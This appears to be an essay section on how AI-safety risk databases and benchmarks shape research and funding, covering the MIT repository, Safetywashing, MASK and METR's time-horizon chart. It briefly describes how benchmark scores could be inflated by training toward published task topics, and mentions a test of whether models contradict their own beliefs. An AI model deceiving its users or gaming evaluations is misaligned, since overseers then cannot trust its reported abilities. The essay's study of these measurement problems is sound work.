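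Multi-agent risks appeared in only 7% of the repository's 74 frameworks, probably because the name is recent. Yet *Expert Survey* (2025), which asked specialists to rate research areas, found that work on interactions between AI agents consistently ranked highly. The survey multiplied each area's ratings for importance and tractability, both out of 5. Oversight of language model agents, for instance, scored 4.67 × 4.22, or about 19.7 out of 25. Multiplying the ratings is useful because funding may achieve little on an important problem that nobody knows how to approach. The samples were small, though, and the score for cyber-capability tests apparently came from only four people.

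### When a database supplies the categories

The Delphi study is an example of the repository's influence. Its 24 risks came from MIT's own taxonomy, according to the team's summary, *Prioritizing risks from AI*. Experts can't separately rate a risk that the taxonomy leaves out or merges with another, however worried they are about it. The two projects also share researchers, including Peter Slattery, so the survey isn't independent evidence that the categories are right.

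Other researchers have also adopted the categories, for example by using MIT's 24 risks to label companies' disclosures. If a count of frameworks, a survey of experts and a study of companies all use the same categories, funders may mistake that overlap for agreement between the findings.

The clearest link to a research agenda is *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of priorities for technical AI safety research that grew out of a conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. It names the MIT repository among about a dozen frameworks it drew on, alongside documents from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, but its main source was the International AI Safety Report.

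This shows that the drafters knew of the repository, but the agenda doesn't trace individual topics to individual frameworks, so it's unclear whether any priority would have been different without the repository. Much of the repository was also irrelevant to the task, since it covers risks such as governance failure and the agenda excludes policy research. Stronger evidence would be an early draft that lacked a topic, a comment that cited the repository, and a final version that included the topic.

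The US standards agency NIST has at least seen the work. It hosts slides by the MIT researcher Neil Thompson, *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management*, which present the repository and the incident tracker. A keeper should record the presentation as an opportunity to influence a standard. A later standard that adopted MIT's categories or cited an incident as the reason for a rule would be evidence of use.

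### How shared tests can narrow research

Databases that rank models may affect research more strongly than those that don't, because researchers can move up the rankings by improving a score. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), Koch, Denton, Hanna and Foster used records from Papers with Code to study which datasets machine learning researchers relied on between 2015 and 2020. Within most kinds of task, researchers increasingly concentrated on fewer datasets. Datasets created by 12 institutions accounted for more than half of all recorded uses. Work on language was a partial exception, with more new datasets and less concentration.

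Concentration has benefits, because nobody can tell whose method works better if every team uses its own test. But it also risks a whole field optimising for the quirks of a few datasets and overlooking problems they don't contain. Koch and colleagues measured the concentration, but they couldn't tell from their records how much of it came from leaderboards and how much from convenience, since a popular dataset is also the easiest to find, download and compare against.

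The pattern looked different in AI safety a few years later. When Röttger and colleagues launched SafetyPrompts in 2024, they found that developers used only a small fraction of the available safety datasets, but that their choices were idiosyncratic, so they were not using a shared set of tests. Koch and colleagues' study has become harder to repeat because Papers with Code closed in 2025 and its records end there.

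A second paper asked whether safety scores measure safety at all. For *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tested many language models in three steps:

1. They combined each model's results on general tests, such as mathematics and reasoning, into one capability score.
2. They ranked the models by that score and by their score on a safety test.
3. They calculated how closely the two rankings matched, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relationship.

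Scores on TruthfulQA, a well-known test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, had a correlation of about 0.8 with capability. A company could therefore climb that ranking by building a more capable model, without any safety research. The correlation also depended on the choice of measure. For calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, one scoring method had a correlation above 0.9 with capability and another had a correlation of about 0.2.

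A safety test whose scores correlate highly with models' general capabilities is a poor guide to what to fund, because funders who rely on it will credit safety researchers for progress that would have happened anyway. The test can still be useful, since some dangers do shrink as models improve, and a false answer harms a user whichever kind of research would have prevented it. A leaderboard can publish the correlation next to each test and recalculate it as new models arrive, because figures from 2024 may no longer hold.

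In 2025, some of the same researchers followed their own advice and released MASK, a test that separates honesty (whether a model contradicts its own beliefs) from accuracy. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. The Singapore Consensus cites both papers, so the criticism had reached at least one research agenda within a year.

### Forecasts and incentives around METR's chart

METR's time-horizon chart is the most prominent current case. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best model's 50% time horizon on software tasks would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. METR then estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. By 5 March, Cotra expected a year-end horizon of more than 100 hours.

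She had other reasons besides the new score. She didn't take the 12-hour figure literally, but noted that Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once. She also pointed to AI agents that had built a web browser and a C compiler, which would have taken people weeks or months. All of this evidence was public, so another forecaster might have made a similar revision without the chart.

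METR's November estimate of about a working week provides a rough check on Cotra's forecast. If a working week means 40 hours, the estimate matches her 80th percentile from January and is well below 100 hours. But the estimate comes from the new suite, while her forecast was for software tasks like those in the old one, so the result doesn't show that she was wrong to revise her forecast.

Broader forecasts depend on the same data. In a note published by METR, a researcher who co-wrote the original time horizon paper discusses a model of AI timelines that assumes horizons will grow faster and faster. Changing one assumption about that acceleration moves the predicted arrival of an AI that can automate coding from 2028 to 2050. The chart contains little evidence about which assumption is right.

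*How to game the METR plot* raises a different worry, that companies could train their models to do well on METR's tasks. In 2025 the best models had horizons between one and four hours, a range with only 14 tasks. METR had published a description of each task's topic, and most tasks in this range were cybersecurity contests or machine learning projects. A company could buy or generate training data on those topics, and solving one or two more tasks would noticeably lengthen its model's horizon. The critic doesn't accuse anyone of doing this deliberately. Companies want models that are good at coding and security anyway, so they could raise the score without trying to.

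The same critic believes the AI safety community changes its research priorities because of the chart and suspects that investors have acted on it too. The critic admits that the evidence about investors is anecdotal.

In the comments, METR staff answered part of the criticism. One pointed out that the exponential trend still appears with other curves, so the choice of a logistic curve didn't create it. But a co-author of the original paper agreed that the limited number and range of tasks was among the main problems.

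METR's note goes further in the critic's direction. Companies can train models on any task that software can score, so it is hard to build automatically scored tasks that don't overestimate how well models do in real work. It also warns against several common readings of the chart:

- The error bars for Opus 4.5 ran from under two hours to over 20, so it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last one.
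- Horizons vary enormously between kinds of work. On tasks that require using a computer by sight, they were 40 to 100 times shorter.
- A 50% horizon of five hours doesn't mean that a person can delegate five-hour tasks, because some work needs a success rate of 98% or more.

The advice to rely on the long-run slope rather than any single model's score is a good answer to people who overreact to one new data point, but it is weaker against the worry about targeting. If companies train harder each year on the kinds of task in the test, the slope will also be too steep.

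METR's comparison of public and private tasks can reveal that a model has seen the public tasks, but not that a company has trained it on cybersecurity in general, because that training will improve its results on both. A better check would use new tasks from fields that companies have little reason to target. The tasks in the new suite that software can't score come closer to this. They may just be harder, though, so the models' poor results on some of them don't prove that the older scores were inflated.

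### Checks a keeper can run

The easiest check is to publish what the database doesn't cover. For each empty category, maintainers can say whether they searched and found nothing or didn't search. They can also list the languages, sources and kinds of harm they left out. Funders can then tell whether an empty category might be a gap in research or just wasn't searched.

Databases should list counts and importance ratings in separate columns. For each risk, a tracker could show how many frameworks mention it, how many studies test a remedy, and how important experts think it is, with the date of each figure. Maintainers shouldn't call a category "neglected" just because its count is low. They could also invite the experts to add risks missing from the taxonomy, so that the ratings don't depend entirely on the maintainers' own categories.

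A log of users should also record what they did with the database. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie), which funds studies of development programmes, sorts recorded uses of its evidence by what happened, such as changing a programme's design or closing one that didn't work. Gaarder presented its tally for 2013 to March 2020. An AI safety database could use three grades: someone cited it, used its data or categories, or made a different decision because of it. The Singapore Consensus would get the first grade, or perhaps the second.

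Keepers should also verify what users tell them about the database's influence. Kim and Hasford describe a workshop at which experts suggested 52 cases where a certain kind of meta-analysis had influenced later trials. Researchers who read the trials' plans and publications could confirm only 28. Automated searches will miss some uses of the database. The Singapore Consensus labels its reference to the MIT repository "Slattery" but lists the authors as Slater, Patel and Rahimi, so a program that matches references by author could miss it. Searching for the title and web address as well would help.

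The most ambitious check is to compare the topics that funders supported before and after a release. Suppose a release highlights multi-agent risks as a gap, and a funder gave the topic 4 of its 80 grants (5%) in the year before and 9 of 90 (10%) in the year after. The share doubled, but with so few grants, a difference at least this large would occur about one time in five even if the funder's preferences had not changed.

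Growth in the whole field can produce the same result. To account for this, keepers can compare the highlighted topics with similar ones that the release didn't highlight. If the similar topics' share rose from 5% to 8% over the same period, the release could account for only two of the five percentage points. Keepers should choose the comparison topics before they see the grants, and classify both years' grants under the same version of the taxonomy.

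Even then, the research may have influenced the database rather than the reverse. MIT added its multi-agent category when research on the subject was already growing, and the same research could have persuaded funders directly. The delay is also a problem. Ker and Roberts allowed five years for a review to affect published trials, and an AI database will have changed many times by then. Asking funders soon after they choose their topics which sources they used is less rigorous, but it is more likely to give the keepers an answer while they can still act on it.
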